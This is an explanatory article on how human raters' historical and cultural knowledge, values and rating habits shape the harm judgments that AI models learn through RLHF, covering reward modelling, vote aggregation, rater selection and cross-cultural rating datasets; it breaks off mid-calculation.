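# Raters' historical and cultural knowledge and the values AI models learn from human feedback

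## How human ratings teach a model what counts as harm

Developers train conversational AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, in stages. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At that stage the model will continue a recipe or a racist joke about equally well, because its training text contained plenty of both. Developers then train it further on human judgments. They show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better, or they ask people to score a response or say whether it is unsafe. These people are called raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers), and the records of their choices are called preference data.

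Some harms are obvious from the text, but raters need background knowledge to recognize others. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text, gives the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often contain no slur and rely on coded language such as accusations of global control. A rater who has never encountered that accusation has a knowledge gap, meaning she lacks a fact, reference or usage she needs to recognize the harm. When most raters share the gap, they mark a harmful response as acceptable, and the model learns from their ratings.

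It is hard to say how common this is, because hardly anyone records what raters know. Of the 135 datasets, 78 come with no information about who the raters were. Only seven include anything about raters' earlier experience with the subject matter, social media or online abuse. Creators who do describe their raters mostly give age, gender or language, and 18 datasets include nationality or other location details. These traits are only a rough guide to what raters know, since plenty of people don't know the history of their own country.

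### From a comparison to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank several responses by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. If more than one rater judged a response, developers combine the judgments, for example by majority vote. This is aggregation.
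3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score any response.
4. They adjust the AI model by trial and error. It produces a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs of responses. The last training step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Instead, a reward model trained to predict the contractors' rankings scored the responses. The reward model started as a version of GPT-3, whose training text surely covered more history than any one contractor knew. But if the contractors had all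 missed a reference in a response, marking the response down for it would have made the reward model's predictions less accurate.

To limit costs, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of these comparisons, so it could not settle them by majority vote. Instead, it combined the contractors' judgments by training a single reward model on thousands of them.

The usual rule for that fitting is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

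P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt. P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model gives A the score r(A) and B the score r(B), and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model's internal settings to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

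The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the assumption that observed preferences are "a noisy reflection" of a single underlying strength that each response has. Raters' reasons are not recorded separately, so clumsy phrasing and a veiled insult both lower a response's score. If only one rater notices the insult, her preference looks like noise.

Scores of this kind can predict raters' choices very well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's reward models against the same formula. Models trained on helpfulness data alone matched raters' choices at very nearly the predicted rates, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues note that the predictions carry over to users only if the raters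 represent them well. A reward model can pass this test and still score a harmful response highly, because the test compares its scores with raters' choices.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that skips the reward model. The method trains the AI model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a copy of the model from before this training.

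Either way the raters' choices are the raw material, except where developers have another AI model do the comparing from written principles.

### What one "unsafe" label mixes together

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a banking crisis and it replies, "You know which families really run the banks." Two raters can disagree about that remark for different reasons.

Two raters may disagree about a remark because only one of them recognizes its harmful meaning. One connects it with the old accusation that Jewish families secretly control world finance, while the other reads it as a complaint about inherited wealth. They may have the same values, and telling the second rater about the accusation could be enough to change her answer.

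The two raters may instead both know the accusation but weigh it differently. One would mark any hint of it unsafe, while the other thinks a hint isn't enough to justify the label when nobody has made a threat. Learning more history won't settle their disagreement, but an instruction might. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both instructions could have ranked the same two responses in opposite orders without learning anything new in between.

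The raters may agree on what the remark means and how bad it is, but use the rating scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one gives the remark 60 because she saves the nineties for calls to violence, while the other gives it 95. If the developer counts everything above 70 as unsafe, the data will show a disagreement that the raters don't have. A single rater's scores can also vary this much. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many ratings record no real preference, describes a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper attributes this to the rater having no view to report, which seems right for a greeting.

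Asking people to rate the same item twice catches this kind of inconsistency, but not a stable difference in how they interpret the item. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who looks perfectly reliable because she always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A rater who misses the same reference every time also looks perfectly reliable.

Asking raters more specific questions helps up to a point. OpenAI at first asked its contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. The new questions included whether the response "denigrates a protected class". Raters have less room to weigh harms differently when they answer a question like this, but one who doesn't know the accusation about the banks will still answer no. Coyne recommends splitting rating tasks into separate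 dimensions and choosing raters differently for each. For the task of recognizing such accusations, that would mean choosing people who know the material.

### A reference that one rater in five knows

A small invented example shows what a vote does to knowledge that few people have. A response contains an insult that rests on a historical reference, and 20% of the raters in the pool know the reference. Those who know it flag the response as unsafe 90% of the time. The rest flag it 10% of the time, for whatever other reason. The share of all ratings that flag it is then

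0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

or 26%. If a developer draws five raters at random and takes the majority, at least three must flag the response, and that happens about 11% of the time. So a vote of five catches the insult less often than one rater working alone, who would catch it 26% of the time. Eleven raters do worse again, at about 4%. Extra raters make the vote a more faithful picture of the pool, and most of this pool sees nothing wrong.

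| Share of pool who know the reference | Share of ratings that flag it | Majority of 5 flags it | Majority of 11 flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| 40% | 42% | 35% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 65% | 71% |

A majority vote among raters is likely to catch a harmful reference only if more than half of the rater pool recognizes it. If fewer than half do, hiring more raters from the same pool makes the vote more likely to miss it.

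A developer could instead call a response unsafe if any one of the five raters flags it. This rule would catch the insult 78% of the time, but it would also mark 41% of harmless responses as unsafe if each rater wrongly flags one in ten. Most dataset creators don't use this rule. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 of the 135 datasets use a simple majority, and nine discard items on which raters disagreed, which in this example would often remove the insult.

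The usual quality check points the wrong way here too. An inter-rater agreement score measures how often raters give the same item the same label. The simplest version is a percentage. Cohen's kappa, a common refinement for two raters, corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they would have agreed on half of the comparisons by guessing, their kappa was roughly 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

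The formula doesn't account for whether the shared answer is correct. In the example, two randomly chosen raters give the response the same label 62% of the time. Removing everyone who knows the reference raises agreement on that response to 82%, so the data looks cleaner even though none of the remaining raters can see the problem. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters all aim at one standard, such as a matter of fact or the designers' own wishes, but a poor one when they are supposed to represent a varied public. Even for matters of fact, agreement helps only if at least one rater knows the fact.

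New raters recruited from the same place as the original ones may have the same gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters had. This is decent evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of a few contractors. But the same vendors supplied both groups, so the comparison would not have revealed a gap common to the whole pool.

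### Who has done the rating

The early published pools of raters were small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. More than 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI considered raters' cultural knowledge. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" It also generally told raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Both measures rely on raters recognizing the limits of their knowledge, but someone who takes a coded insult for small talk has no reason to skip it. The screening also tested whether candidates flagged the same sensitive passages as OpenAI's researchers,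 with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Candidates would therefore have lost marks for flagging something the researchers had missed.

Anthropic instead let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant when it collected its data. Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers, mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and chose whom to keep by how well they wrote. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. For the harm data, the workers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two responses. On average, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Readers can't tell from the paper how much of the disagreement came from knowledge, values or carelessness.

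Other rater pools of the period look similar. All the raters in DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language; 81% were white and about 3% were 65 or older. Narrow pools are still used, at least in academic work. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) relied on 16 raters, all men from one country with some training in machine learning.

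Commercial rating has since moved towards professionals. Mercor, a start-up whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, has a workforce of more than 30,000, according to the journalist Josh Dzieza, writing for The Verge and New York Magazine. A Chinese account of the same business, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions and ideal answers, then drew up detailed criteria for what made each answer ideal. Such criteria can let others apply a specialist's knowledge, but they can also leave out whatever their writer didn't think of.

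The data companies advertise their experts' careers, but it is hard to tell from a career in finance or copywriting whether someone would catch the remark about the banks. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees among these workers. Mercor recruited a former journalist who goes by Katya, allowing her 45 minutes between signing the contract and the introductory call. She graded real conversations with a chatbot, partly on whether its tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

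## Three views of why raters disagree about harm

Explanations for disagreements like the one about the banks come from largely separate literatures in philosophy, computer science and survey research. On the missing-knowledge view, many disagreements arise because some raters know things that others do not. On the plural-values view, many reflect different but legitimate values. On the weak-measurement view, many come from unstable answers, unclear questions and individual rating habits. Hardly anyone thinks one of these explains every disagreement, but developers will spend their money differently depending on which explanation they consider first.

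### Missing knowledge

The argument for the missing-knowledge view runs roughly like this:

1. Some text is harmful because of a history or a way of life that the text doesn't mention.
2. A rater who doesn't know about it can't recognize the harm, however careful and well-meaning she is.
3. People don't acquire this knowledge at random. Those on the receiving end of a harm, and those who have studied it, are more likely to have it.
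4. If every rater counts equally, people who couldn't have seen the harm can outvote people who did.

So developers should look for raters who have the relevant knowledge, and give them more say.

The philosopher Charles Mills often wrote about why some people have such knowledge and others don't. In *Ignorance, Innocent and Otherwise* (2022), an interview by Adam Ferner, Mills calls some ignorance innocent, such as a layperson's ignorance of quantum mechanics. In other cases, people could easily learn something but have reasons not to look. Mills uses the term "white ignorance" for ignorance that white racial domination produces and that helps sustain that domination. He attributes it to the way schooling, inherited culture and a person's place in society affect what she learns, not to any difference in white people's brains. One of his examples is a book by James Whitman, who found in the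 archives that Nazi lawyers had used American race law as a model for the Nuremberg Laws. Whitman was puzzled that no American scholar had made the connection before, since the documents were readily available.

Mills also counts learning a detailed set of false beliefs as ignorance. A rater who has learned a false account of some history may not change her answer when a developer tells her the true one, because she already has an explanation and may like it.

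Miranda Fricker, another philosopher, describes a gap that better schooling couldn't have filled. Before feminist activists coined the term "sexual harassment", women who experienced it had no good way to explain what was happening to them, even to one another. In Fricker's best-known case, Carmita Wood left her job because of it, gave "personal reasons" when she applied for unemployment insurance, and was denied. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a society lacks a concept because the people who need it have had little part in shaping the society's shared concepts. If a developer had given raters a list of harms in those years, the list would not have included sexual harassment.

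In that situation, no choice of raters would have solved the problem. But groups often understand their own experience well while outsiders lack the concepts to make sense of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* credits this point to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who blames segregation, since people who mostly talk to one another come to see the world alike. Her account fits rating better than Fricker's because some people already have the knowledge, and a developer could find them.

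*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which proposes questions for documenting who rated a dataset and how, argues that raters can gain expertise in a problem by living with it, much as doctors gain expertise in reading scans through practice. It notes that women experience more sexual harassment online than men, and that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to call it abuse. The second finding supports the argument less than it seems to, since the women might simply have a lower threshold for calling something abuse. A study by Kim and others, described in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023), tests knowledge more directly. It compared labels from the people who wrote the posts, who presumably knew what they were referring to, with labels from outsiders. The outsiders were less likely to pick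 up implicit references to bullying.

An obvious objection is that all this amounts to believing people because of the group they belong to, when groups are not that uniform. McGoey (2024) argues in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology* that the idea of "white ignorance" treats white people as a monolith and obscures what poor people of different races have in common, though Mills does say in the interview that there are many kinds of domination and that they interact. The members of a group who gain influence also usually differ from the rest. Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that getting into a room where people make decisions is itself an advantage, and that the people worst affected by an injustice are seldom there. Online rating has the same problem. Díaz and colleagues cite evidence that the digital crowd in poorer countries over-represents educated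 young men from the local elite.

Standpoint theory is most often accused of this mistake, but it has a decent answer. Suppose a city hires an architect without a disability to make a block accessible to people with disabilities. A wheelchair user may know better than the architect what needs changing. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023) opens with an example like this and explains the advantage in two ways. The wheelchair user may have more evidence, or she may have developed better habits of noticing. But Toole adds that a thorough understanding of how a disadvantage works takes effort, much as expertise takes training. Disadvantaged people don't get it automatically, and outsiders can acquire it too.

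In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole describe practical deference, in which people accept what experts say because they lack the time to learn the subject, though they could if they had to. Most people defer to climate scientists in this way. Tilton and Toole reject the idea that people who haven't suffered oppression can never know some truths about it, and they want institutions to include disadvantaged people without simply adopting their verdicts. For a developer, this suggests testing candidate raters on what they know and hiring anyone who passes. If nobody can test that knowledge, the developer could use candidates' backgrounds instead, which Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* also allows in a footnote.

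Knowledge can also lead raters to make mistakes. Díaz and colleagues describe a finding by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who asked people to mark where a text states a relation between medical terms. Medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark relations that the text didn't state, because they already knew the relations were true. A historian of antisemitism could likewise start to see the old accusation in every complaint about bankers. If she were asked to name the reference she had in mind, a colleague could check whether the remark resembles it.

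### Plural values

Two raters can both know the history behind "You know which families really run the banks" and still disagree about whether a chatbot may say it. Defenders of the plural-values view think that much disagreement about harm is like this. Their argument goes:

1. Whether a response is harmful enough to count as unsafe depends on how much weight a person gives to offence, open discussion, children's safety and so on.
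2. People who agree on the facts weigh these things differently, and often no independent standard settles who is right.
3. The same chatbot talks to all of them, so whoever sets the weights sets them for everybody else.
4. A developer who treats the minority's answers as mistakes shuts those people out of the decision without answering them.

They recommend recruiting raters who represent the people affected, and keeping the disagreements in the data.

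In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write that "there is no single objective truth" about hate speech, although some beliefs about it are more widely accepted than others. They cite an eight-country study by Jiang and others in which people differed a lot over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Looking at the spread of answers, which a majority vote discards, therefore helps a developer find the contested items.

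AI researchers who want to preserve disagreement among raters often call their aim pluralistic alignment. Ghafouri and colleagues list some of the proposals: fitting a model to each user, training reward models to predict a range of scores, and showing which values a response trades off. Perspectivism, a related movement in data labelling, keeps each rater's judgment separate so that later users of the data can see who thought what.

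Raters' own explanations give some support to the idea that values contribute to their disagreements. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) collected harm ratings from 637 people on 1,000 AI-generated images, along with 5,372 optional comments. Raters brought up considerations that the task's categories (bias, sex and violence) didn't cover. Some were upset by distorted faces, and one called a picture of red paint "scary" because most people would take it for blood. On average, raters thought the images would harm other people more than themselves. The study's claims about specific moral values are less well supported. It used GPT-4o to find moral themes in the comments, but in a test on text that trained people had already labelled, GPT-4o found only a fifth of the passages about purity, the value behind moral disgust. A third of the raters left no comments, so their reasons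 are unknown.

Defenders of this view are especially wary of treating dissent as ignorance. A rater may know exactly where the accusation about the banks comes from and still think that adults should be able to read such a remark and judge it for themselves. A developer could send her a reading list. But if she reads it and gives the same answer, and the developer sends a longer list, the developer is no longer teaching her history but waiting for her to agree.

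But a rating alone doesn't show whether it reflects the rater's values or a gap in their knowledge. In the earlier example of an insult that one rater in five understands, 74% of raters would mark the response acceptable. A model trained to preserve the spread of ratings would learn that about three-quarters of people tolerate the insult, when most of them never noticed it. Röttger and colleagues concede that developers who invite raters' own opinions can't easily tell a real difference of belief from a mistake.

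A defender of the view can reply that developers should first give everyone the relevant facts, then preserve whatever disagreement remains. Wang and Díaz's paper describes a similar proposal from Taylor Sorensen and others to represent people by the values they endorse on reflection. That would be a fair compromise if someone neutral could choose the facts. It could also be expensive, since Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One study they cite had 641 raters but covered only 15 examples.

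### Weak measurement

Ghafouri and colleagues think that everyone arguing about whose preferences should count has skipped a step, which is to find out whether the answers are preferences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question at different times, gave answers that were close to random. They seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness, or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Applied to raters, the argument is:

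1. People will answer questions on which they have no opinion.
2. When the subject does engage them, they often put an opinion together on the spot, and the wording or the order of the questions can change it.
3. Even people with steady opinions may be answering different questions, because they understand words like "harmful" differently.
4. When two raters differ for any of these reasons, weighting or preserving their answers won't recover anybody's knowledge or values.

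The remedy is to ask better questions, give raters explicit rules, and check that their answers hold still before training a model on them.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which some raters scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example of one rater's scores | What to do with it |
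|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a reply to "Hello" | Leave it out or count it for less |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever came to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" | Improve the question and read the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A slip, or a confusing task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
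| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully formed | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by asking whether the content gives people anything to have an opinion about, so the sorting depends partly on the researchers' guesses about what people care about.

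A knowledge gap has no obvious place in this table. A rater who always misses the accusation about the banks gives steady answers, so she would land in the bottom row and the developer would train on her answers. But a rater who learned about the accusation between two sessions would change her score and look unreliable. To catch steady differences of interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

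Explicit rules are the other half of the remedy, and Röttger and colleagues ran a small experiment on them. They distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for a rater's own opinion, from prescriptive ones, which ask her to apply somebody else's standard. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

- One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Any two of its members agreed on about 74% of posts on average, and the group's Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.20.
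- Another group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines to consult. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.78.
- The last group got the question about criteria with only a short definition of hate speech. Its members agreed on 73% of posts, with a kappa of 0.15.

Mentioning criteria had no effect by itself, but the detailed guidelines made a very large difference. Developers who want raters to apply one policy consistently should therefore write it out in detail. The experiment is much weaker evidence about why the first group disagreed, because all three views predict that such guidelines would increase agreement. The guidelines may have cleared up a vague question, but they also told raters whose values to apply, and they may have taught some raters things about hate speech that they hadn't known.

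Bhandari concludes that developers who have a precise rulebook can hire almost anyone as a rater, and need people with inside experience mainly when they want a variety of opinions. That seems right for harms the rulebook describes, but Röttger and colleagues warn that writing the rulebook takes knowledge of the topic. Facebook's moderation guidelines ran to 300 pages in 2021, and no set of rules covers every case. If the rulebook's writers have never heard of a coded insult, raters who follow detailed rules could agree almost perfectly that the insult is harmless.

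It would help to know which rule a rater had in mind. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a method for recording this and found only one earlier project that required such a record, a 2023 effort to label antisemitism. If raters could also report harms that no rule covers, these records would let a developer distinguish a rater who missed the accusation about the banks from one who saw it but found no rule against it.

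Defenders of current practice usually say that careless and unstable answers cancel out across thousands of ratings, which is true if errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts. This is a good reason to doubt that the errors cancel out, but it doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, because somebody who scores almost everything near 100 will also look very consistent.

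### What raters are for

Even if a developer knew exactly why two raters disagreed, it would still have to decide whose answer to use, which depends on what it hired them to do. Coyne argues that developers seldom make this clear, and describes three possible roles.

Raters in the extension role apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". The designers can overrule a rater they think is wrong. Raters in the evidence role tell the designers things they don't know about the facts or about what the public thinks. Raters in the authority role settle the question. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers, even when the designers disagree, because its members represent the public.

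| Role | Whom to choose | A fitting question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' answers, or with one another | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Compare raters with one another | A yes or no is usually enough |
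| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't expect agreement | By whatever method is fair; majority vote is the usual starting point |

The remark about the banks could get a different answer in each row. A historian can confirm that it repeats an old antisemitic accusation, but most people might not find it offensive if they don't recognize the accusation. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, which leaves open whether the community is everyone who uses the chatbot or the people the remark insults.

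Expertise matters most when raters supply evidence about facts. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem to suggest that a majority verdict may be good enough in these cases. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a bigger group is more likely to reach the right answer. If each is more likely to be wrong, a bigger group does worse, as with the insult that one rater in five understood. The quality of the verdict therefore depends on which raters are chosen, and Coyne accepts that developers may prefer experts for difficult judgments and even exclude everyone else.

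For the same reason, a pool of raters who supply facts should be diverse but needn't be representative. Suppose 2% of the public would recognize a certain insult. A random sample of 50 people would include one such person on average, but more than a third of such samples would include none. A developer looking for that insult should hire several people who know it, even though this makes the pool less representative.

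When raters serve in the authority role, selecting or weighting them by their knowledge of history could be illegitimate. Their only claim to decide for others is that they are a fair sample of them, and the sample is no longer fair if the developer removes people who fail a history test or counts their answers for less. Some American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and few people would now defend those tests on the grounds that literate voters know more. The developer would also choose which history to test, so its own judgment would decide the outcome while the raters appeared to. Coyne warns about this sort of arrangement because it shifts responsibility for a harmful model onto raters who never really had control.

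Raters' knowledge can still matter there. Coyne borrows an idea from the philosopher David Estlund, who points out that people accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors come from the public at random and partly because juries tend to get things right. Courts show all jurors the same evidence and don't give better-educated ones extra votes. A developer could do the same by explaining a reference to every rater and then counting their answers equally.

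### Which facts would decide between them

An experiment could test which of the three views best explains disagreement about a particular item. A developer might ask 400 people whether the remark about the banks is unsafe, then ask them again a week later, after explaining the accusation to half of them. If the missing-knowledge view is right about this item, most people who first called the remark safe and then got the explanation will change their answers. If the people who got the explanation show that they understood it but still divide much as before, that favours the plural-values view. If the people who got no explanation change their answers about as often as those who did, the question was probably a poor one. The developer would also need to include some harmless remarks about banks, because people who have just read about antisemitism may guess what the experimenter wants and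 flag everything.

Researchers have studied parts of this separately. Some have measured how much disagreement appears when one person answers the same question twice, and how much follows raters' country, race or age. Both the missing-knowledge and the plural-values views would lead us to expect differences between such groups. Psychologists have tested whether people who know more about past racism see more of it in the present, an idea they call the Marley hypothesis. A further question is whether people who learn the same facts then agree about what is harmful, or only about what a remark means.

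Finally, the views differ on whether to keep rare answers. If only one rater in twenty flags a response, she may know something the others don't, she may belong to a minority with different values, or she may have clicked the wrong button. Developers would have to ask her why she flagged it to know which.

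## How much raters' country and background explain

Very few developers record why a rater flagged a response, so researchers mostly study whether people of different countries, ages or races rate the same material differently. On average they do, but only slightly. A rater's country poorly predicts how she will rate a typical item, though it seems to matter a great deal for a small share of items. Very little of this research measures what raters know, so differences between countries could reflect values, upbringing or rating habits just as well as knowledge.

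### Eight usable datasets

The widest comparison comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They looked for datasets of safety ratings that record both where raters come from and demographics such as age and gender. They found 1,062 candidates by following citations from well-known datasets and searching the main AI conferences, but only eight qualified.

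*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the study best suited to comparing countries. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 4,554 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each comment had ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions, so differences between regions can't come from their raters having seen different comments. The researchers chose comments likely to divide people. Half were comments on which earlier raters had tended to disagree, and most of the rest mention gender, sexual orientation or religion. Ordinary comments would probably produce less disagreement.

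DICES, which Lora Aroyo and others published in 2023, contains safety ratings of conversations with chatbots. In its larger part, DICES-990, people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with about 50 ratings per conversation. In CREHate, by Nayeon Lee and others, raters from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged the same 1,580 posts for hate speech.

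PRISM covers far more countries, but each rater scored chatbot replies from their own conversations. If Brazilians and Germans give different scores, they may simply have talked about different things.

The remaining four datasets are Severity, NLPositionality, DIVE and CulturalFrames. Severity, the eight-country study by Jiang and others, asked how upsetting people find 66 kinds of harmful content. NLPositionality covers hate speech, and DIVE and CulturalFrames both cover AI-generated images. None of the eight datasets balances its raters by culture, age, gender and ethnicity all at once.

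### What a cultural zone adds

Saakyan and colleagues group countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family, authority and tolerance. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two scales capture most of the differences between countries in that survey. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and having a say in public life. Countries with similar positions and histories form a zone even if they are far apart, so the Philippines belongs to the "Latin America" zone.

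They then fit a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + demographics(i) + zone(i) + rater(i) + item(j) + leftover(i, j)

Here i stands for the rater and j for the item. The item term is how harmful people in general find the item. The rater term is how high or low this person tends to rate everything, beyond what her demographics and zone would predict. Whatever remains is the leftover. (For yes-or-no ratings, the sum gives the log-odds of a "yes" instead of the rating itself.)

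Saakyan and colleagues fit the model without the zone term and then with it to see what culture adds. If raters from some zones tend to give higher ratings than raters from others, the zone term accounts for some of the variation previously attributed to individual raters, and the variance of the rater terms shrinks. The table shows how much it shrank in each dataset when the zone term was added to a model that already included demographics. The rater counts are the ones Saakyan and colleagues list for each dataset, but some models left out some of these raters, such as D3CODE's raters in the United Arab Emirates.

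| Dataset | What people rated | Raters listed | Drop in between-rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Online comments | 4,309 living in 21 countries | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Online posts | 1,039 of five nationalities | 1.1% |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1,416 living in eight countries | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 505, nearly all from one zone | 2.1% (could be chance) |
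| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 living in the US or India | 6.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 born in 69 countries | 1.1% |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 living in the US or UK, born in 50 countries | None |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 379 born in ten countries | 18.5% |

Adding zone improved the model's predictions by more than chance would in six of the eight datasets, all except DIVE and NLPositionality. It reduced between-rater variance by an average of 4.6%, or 5.1% if the model left out demographics. Demographics alone reduced it by a similar amount, 5.3%.

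The CulturalFrames dataset raises the average, which is 2.7% for the other seven datasets. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a separate set of pictures for stereotypes. If the image generators drew one culture more crudely than another, the model's estimate of how much raters' zone matters could include that difference.

These percentages also cover only the differences between raters' general tendencies, which make up about 22% of all the variation in D3CODE's ratings, so zone explains roughly 1% of the total. Still, on a scale from 0 to 4, people in the "African-Islamic" zone rated comments about 0.3 points more offensive on average than people in English-speaking countries did, and people in the "Confucian" zone rated them about 0.2 points less offensive.

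The effects of demographics and country can also be hard to separate. In DIVE, zone predicted ratings when it was the only predictor, but added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender. D3CODE didn't record ethnicity, so some of its apparent country effect could be an effect of ethnicity. It was also the only dataset in which the effects of demographics clearly differed between zones. Women rated comments about 0.26 points more offensive than men did in English-speaking countries, but about 0.28 points less offensive in the Confucian zone. A developer who recruited equal numbers of men and women everywhere would still not know in which direction gender affected the ratings.

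### A remark about the Catholic Church

The model describes how people from a zone rate in general. To find the items that split people by culture, Saakyan and colleagues looked at each item separately and sorted raters into four broader groups, according to which half of each values scale their country falls in. One group, for example, is raters from countries that are both secular and high on self-expression.

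One example is a comment from D3CODE that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

Thirteen people is a small sample, so the researchers estimate how a majority of each wider group would vote. Before seeing any votes, they assume that the share of the group who would call the comment harmful is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If k of n raters call it harmful, the updated estimate is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each share now is.

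- For the secular group, 0 of 8 gives Beta(1, 9). The probability that more than half of the group would call the comment harmful is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.
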